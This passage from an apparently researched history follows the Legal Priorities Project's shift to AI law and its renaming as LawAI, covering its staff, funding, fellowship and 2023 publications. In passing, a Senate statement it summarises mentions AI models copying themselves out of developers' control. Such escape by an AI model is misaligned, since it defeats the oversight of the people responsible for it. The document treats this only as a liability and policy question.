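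The comparison depends on that reduction of one in 10,000. If the true figure is one in a million, Law B saves only 8,000 lives in expectation and Law A is the better choice. If Law B drives developers to a country with weaker rules and raises the risk by one in 10,000, it causes 800,000 deaths in expectation. Nobody can measure differences this small. Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but they could not tell from the world's survival whether the risk had been 1 per cent or 0.99 per cent.

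LPP admitted that such forecasting is "by no means an easy task" and that the hypothesis might fail entirely. It wanted to work with experienced forecasters and run experiments on how judges and officials would interpret terms such as "existential risk". The experiments could show whether a law would apply in an emergency, but not whether applying it would prevent the catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that focusing only on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and it finds the arguments for that view of the future inadequate. If the essay is right, a law could also matter greatly by steering humanity towards one of the better futures among the many in which it survives. A few cases might still matter far more than the rest, but they would be harder to identify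 than LPP's focus on extinction and similar disasters suggests.

LPP treated the hypothesis as something to experiment with, and expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis of measures that it or others already considered promising. It also distinguished between finding the best law and persuading a government to pass it. For persuasion, it pointed to work that favours ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't require officials to share a longtermist view of the future.

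### When did the shift begin?

LPP wrote that its shift towards AI had started in 2022, and there are signs of this from before the collapse. It had already hired Maas to work on law and AI. It had tried to publish an updated research agenda before its summer institute in September, but repeatedly delayed it. It discussed its theory of change for months, and conversations with policymakers helped it reconsider its priorities in the second half of the year.

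These signs show that LPP was already rethinking its work when FTX failed, but not how far it would have gone without the collapse. LPP didn't publish the delayed agenda in 2022, so outsiders can't compare the plan from before the collapse with the one from May 2023. The priority on US law is especially hard to date.

Some of LPP's reasons also came too late to have started the shift, including Microsoft's release of Bing Chat in February 2023 and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the timing of LPP's later decisions doesn't show how much each event affected them. Shorter timelines and growing agreement on interventions are more likely to have started the shift.

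Bliss's explanation, that AI rose in priority as new legal and political opportunities appeared, supports LPP's account. But he was spending a year at LPP as a senior research fellow and reviewed parts of the annual report before publication, so he is not an independent source. LawAI's own later history leaves out FTX and the wariness of longtermism. In it, LawAI says that the founders explored several fields, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge, and saw a lack of rigorous legal research on it.

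The annual report was also an appeal for donations, so LPP had an obvious reason to present its change of direction as considered rather than forced, and to stress a cause that its likely donors already cared about. LPP still openly acknowledged that the long debate over its theory of change had sometimes left staff unsure how their own goals fitted the organisation's, and it listed FTX among the developments that had changed its strategy.

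LPP described damage to longtermism's reputation there. Elsewhere in the report, it discussed money as a limit on how many people it could hire and how large its programmes could be. LPP didn't say publicly that the loss of FTX's grants also affected its choice of subjects, though it may have been franker in the confidential version for major donors.

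## What changed in its staff, programmes and research during 2023?

In 2023 LPP put most of its research effort into AI, as it had said it would. It moved towards American law more slowly, producing a few short pieces on it and several hundred pages on AI governance in general.

### Staff and board

LPP began 2023 with the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff, up from 6.1 in 2022. In May, it was considering hiring a senior researcher in US law, a specialist in drafting legislation, or both, but it planned no formal search. No such recruit is credited on its 2023 work. The American research came mainly from Mackenzie Arnold, who had been on leave for a judicial clerkship, and from Suzanne Van Arsdale and Kevin Frazier.

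LPP's tax returns, as reported by ProPublica, show that officers' pay and other salaries together rose from $434,119 in 2022 to $475,426 in 2023. A change in bookkeeping explains most of the rise in officers' pay alone, from $34,533 to $192,573. The 2022 figure is exactly what Eric Martínez earned as treasurer, so LPP must have counted Christoph Winter's salary elsewhere that year. Winter's pay rose by less than $2,000.

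LPP's staff count included contractors who worked closely with it, but a nonprofit reports contractors' fees separately from salaries. The salary figures therefore wouldn't show if LPP had let some contractors go.

The board changed more visibly when Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who both worked at OpenAI, left in September 2023. Winter, Martínez and Jonas Schuett remained. The public record contains no explanation for the departures. LPP was starting to advise on how the United States should regulate companies like OpenAI, and may not have wanted two of its five directors to be on OpenAI's payroll. But they may simply have been busy, and O'Keefe soon came back in another role.

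### One summer programme instead of two

LPP had wanted to run at least one summer programme in 2023, and ideally two. One was a repeat of the Summer Institute, a week in Oxford for newcomers, again with about 35 people. The other was a research fellowship for five to ten people who were already familiar with longtermism.

The Legal Priorities Project seems to have held its fellowship in 2023, but not its institute. It used its forum account to advertise the fellowship and a dinner during a conference in Boston, but no institute that year. LawAI later counted its Summer Institute on Law and AI among the events it launched in 2025, which also suggests there was none in 2023.

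By the time applications opened, LPP had redesigned the fellowship around AI. In *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), LPP offered fellows a $10,000 stipend for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work between July and October. Each would lead a project with help from LPP's researchers. Applicants needed legal training and an interest in existential risk, but no experience with AI. LPP no longer asked for familiarity with longtermism, and didn't use the word in the announcement.

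Three of the nine suggested topics were explicitly about American law: the major questions doctrine, the First Amendment, and the powers that federal agencies already had over transformative AI. Others concerned lawsuits and liability, including whether developing such AI should count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with explosives. Someone who engages in such an activity generally has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. LPP also suggested designing an international organisation for AI, comparing the influence of different countries' laws, and writing a syllabus for a university course. It would accept projects on its older subjects only in exceptional cases.

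LPP received 864 applications, nearly twice as many as for the 2022 institute. Only 122 of them, or 14 per cent, came from the United States, which was a problem because LPP was trying to build its knowledge of American law.

A reader of the announcement gave a likely explanation, which was that the 6 July deadline was too late. Students at good law schools settle their summer plans well before late June, so most of them couldn't commit to two or three months of full-time work. The reader added that LPP had made a similar mistake with its writing competition the year before and was undermining expensive projects by announcing them so late, and wondered whether the funder was at fault.

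LPP agreed about the timing but replied that the funder would pay only if LPP found suitable applicants, so a failed search would have used little more than staff time. People outside American law schools could also apply, and a good first year would make it easier to raise money earlier for the next one. LPP didn't name the funder, but Open Philanthropy's grant for a summer fellowship is dated August, after the deadline, which fits this account. The $75,000 would have covered seven stipends.

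This was a sensible gamble for an organisation short of money. It also shows how funding could affect who took part, because LPP knew the American academic calendar but couldn't work to it. LPP did better the next year, setting a deadline of 16 February for fellowships starting in June or later (LawAI, 2024). Applications still fell to 638 in 2024, but the earlier date may have brought in more of the American students it had missed.

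### How well did GPT-4 do on the bar exam?

In May 2023 Martínez re-examined OpenAI's well-known claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, the test that most American states use to license lawyers.

A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison. Martínez found that the 90th percentile roughly matched figures from a February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than candidates in general. He therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups, using results from a July sitting and national data from the exam's organisers. These are the estimates in the version he published in a journal in 2024:

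| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The comparison with people who passed is the most relevant one for anyone thinking of giving a lawyer's work to GPT-4. The model passed comfortably, but it did worse than most of them on essays, which are closer to that work than multiple-choice questions are. Martínez also doubted the essay score because of how the people who tested GPT-4 had graded its answers. His own percentiles are approximate because they rest on assumptions about how the scores in each group were spread.

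The paper is relevant to safety evaluations, one of the measures that had persuaded LPP to work more on AI, though it isn't about existential risk or American regulation. If a company can make a model look stronger by choosing a convenient comparison group, it could make a model look safer in the same way. Martínez similarly concluded that developers should evaluate their models rigorously and openly.

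### Four reviews of AI governance

Most of LPP's pages on AI in 2023 came from Matthijs Maas. In September he and José Jaime Villalobos published a review of proposals for new international AI institutions. People were then calling for "an IAEA for AI" or "a CERN for AI", after the UN's nuclear agency and the European physics laboratory. Maas and Villalobos sorted such proposals by what the institution would do, and arrived at seven models. The examples here show each function at work in another field:

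- **Scientific consensus:** assessing the evidence, as the UN's climate panel does.
- **Political consensus and norms:** bringing governments together to agree on goals, as the annual climate conferences do.
- **Coordination of policy and regulation:** aligning national rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.
- **Enforcement:** checking that countries obey standards or restrictions, as the IAEA does when it inspects nuclear sites.
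- **Stabilisation and emergency response:** preparing for crises and containing them, as the World Health Organization does in epidemics.
- **Joint research:** pooling money and scientists, as CERN does.
- **Distribution of benefits:** spreading access to a technology, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.

This is useful because the IAEA both inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and energy. Two governments could both support an "IAEA for AI" while one wants inspections and the other wants access to the technology. Maas and Villalobos also collected criticisms of each model and examples that earlier writers had neglected. They didn't say which model was best, and they left for later research how well each one works and whether one institution could combine several functions.

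In late November, Maas (2023) introduced three more reports, totalling 283 pages, in *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*.

Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) surveys the field's vocabulary, including 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms. Definitions matter to lawyers because they determine whom a law covers. A definition based on what a model can do would close the loophole in computing-power thresholds, but it is harder to check in advance whether a model meets it. A second report discusses metaphors for AI. An official who thinks of AI as a weapon will probably look to export controls, while one who thinks of it as a consumer product will probably look to safety standards and liability.

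Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) divides research in the field into three kinds: work that clarifies the problems, work that identifies who could act and what powers they have, and work that recommends policies. LPP had promised in May to concentrate on legal powers and specific recommendations, which fall under the second and third kinds, but the review covers the whole field, including work far from law.

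These reports were in the format LPP had said it would use more, and each opened with a short summary and tables for readers in a hurry. They probably helped researchers and new fellows more than officials, who had little use for 101 definitions. LPP had planned the reports on definitions and on the literature as companions to a handbook, in which Maas would compare the strengths and drawbacks of 15 approaches to governing transformative AI. LawAI's list of publications for 2023 includes the companions but not the handbook, which would have been more helpful to someone with a decision to make.

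### Work on American law

LPP's first American project after the announcement was about cost-benefit analysis and didn't focus on AI. In April 2023 the White House budget office proposed new instructions for federal agencies, known as Circular A-4, and asked the public for comments. LPP had planned to draft comments on this subject since its 2022 writing competition. Winter, Van Arsdale and Frazier drafted them in June, and LawAI has since published a version.

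They asked the office to make clear that agencies should consider even very unlikely catastrophes, and to set a minimum period over which agencies must look for costs and benefits. They also wanted agencies to include future generations when working out which groups gain or lose from a rule. The most radical suggestion was a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, $1 billion of damage a century from now counts as only about $52 million today, while at zero it counts in full.

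They argued that discounting assumes people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, which isn't true of something a rule destroys for good. This is a fair point about the thing destroyed, but the money an agency spends on saving it could have been invested, so the agency still needs some way to compare present costs with future losses.

They also praised the British government for including the risk of catastrophe in its discount rate. But in the British formula, a higher risk raises the rate, so future benefits count for less. That makes sense as a way to allow for the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy them, but it gives officials no extra reason to prevent the catastrophe.

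The budget office finished its revision in November 2023 and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, so any influence LPP had on the text lasted little more than a year.

*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) was much closer to the plan. In a few pages of questions and answers, it explained how Congress and federal agencies could define the most advanced AI models in law and keep the definition up to date. LawAI lists the piece under August 2023, but the citation it recommends is dated August 2024.

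The main difficulty is speed, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final version. Estimates from several agencies range from six months to more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. At that average pace, an agency that started in August 2023 would have finished in early 2027, after several generations of new models.

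Van Arsdale and Frazier described some ways around this. Congress can let an agency update a definition faster, or write a technical standard into a statute so that later versions apply automatically. An agency can sometimes skip the comment stage in an emergency. They also suggested learning from the rules for generic drugs, which get an easier review if they are similar enough to a drug already on the market. A regulator could similarly compare a new AI model with earlier ones, though two similar-looking models may differ in ways nobody has yet tested for.

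The most prominent American work came on 8 November, when Arnold spoke at a forum on AI, privacy and liability convened by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) argued that existing law would often let developers escape responsibility. For instance, if a criminal uses an AI model to help make a weapon, a court may decide that the criminal's act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. The victims could then sue only the criminal, who probably can't pay.

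Arnold's main answer was strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. It would apply to attacks on critical infrastructure, to harm from biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and to harm from models that act on their own, for example by copying themselves out of the developer's control. Developers would also have to test models for dangerous abilities before release and monitor them afterwards. Arnold wanted Congress to declare that AI systems are products under product liability law and that Section 230, one of the four American topics LPP had listed in May, doesn't protect generative AI.

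Some of these proposals conflict, as Arnold acknowledged. If a company is liable when someone steals its model, but not when it gives the model away, it has a reason to give the model away. Making companies liable in both cases would remove that incentive but could discourage open-source development. Arnold suggested exempting smaller developers, or protecting companies that meet certain conditions. Because lawsuits come only after the harm, Arnold also proposed duties that apply beforehand for harms that would be hard to repair.

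Excluding two papers written mainly by researchers elsewhere, LawAI's list for May to November 2023 has eight items. Three are about US law, and only two of those are about AI. By length, US law makes up a far smaller share. Finding people who can write about subjects such as the First Amendment takes much longer than announcing new priorities, so the list reflects the people LPP had already hired. Its experienced AI researcher, Maas, worked on global governance, and Villalobos was an international lawyer.

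In May, LPP had said that it had limited policy experience and would join existing efforts instead of starting its own. Its American work followed this cautious approach to politics, since the budget office had asked for comments and Schumer had convened the forum.

### What happened to the older projects?

LPP's biosecurity work disappeared from public view. Laurens Prins was turning the 2022 survey of experts into a report on ten objectives that legal action might help to achieve. LPP described this report as internal in one place, but said elsewhere that it planned to publish its biosecurity reports in the spring. LawAI's list includes no biosecurity publications for the rest of 2023, though LPP may have finished the report and shared it privately.

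LPP's work on future generations declined more gradually. It posted a summary of its survey of legal academics on the forum in September, and its comment on Circular A-4 relied throughout on the interests of future generations. LPP had allowed for opportunities of this kind in May. Winter, Villalobos and Maas had nearly finished a paper arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce existential risk, and Martínez and Winter were testing how real judges would apply different laws in imagined catastrophes. Neither project is in LawAI's list for 2023.

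Some of the AI projects were slow too. Maas was due to deliver his book on AI governance to Oxford University Press in August 2023, and it came out in 2025. Such delays are normal in academic work, so a missing publication is not reliable evidence of a change in priorities.

### From LPP to LawAI

Arnold addressed the Senate forum on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, and Maas used the same name when he posted his three reports on 28 November. LawAI (2024) introduced itself as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project" in *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* on 8 February 2024, so the new name became public between those dates. LawAI has since put the new name on older work, including the June 2023 comment, which can make the change look earlier than it was.

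LawAI attributes its new identity to a decision to work only on AI. That decision went further than the May 2023 plan, which had still included other subjects. The old name suited an organisation that compared problems and chose among them, but by early 2024 the organisation had settled on AI.

LawAI also found the American expertise it had wanted. The 2024 return lists O'Keefe, who had led a policy team at OpenAI, as director of research. By then Van Arsdale was research manager, and Charlie Bullock had joined as a research fellow and was writing about the powers of federal agencies. Robert Trager, who had led one of the outside papers on LawAI's 2023 list, joined the board in April. Officers' pay and other salaries nearly doubled in 2024, to $888,142.

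LawAI now has one team for US law and policy, which Arnold directs, one for EU law, and one for longer-term ideas such as AI systems that refuse to break the law. Its core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to grow by another 50% in 2026.
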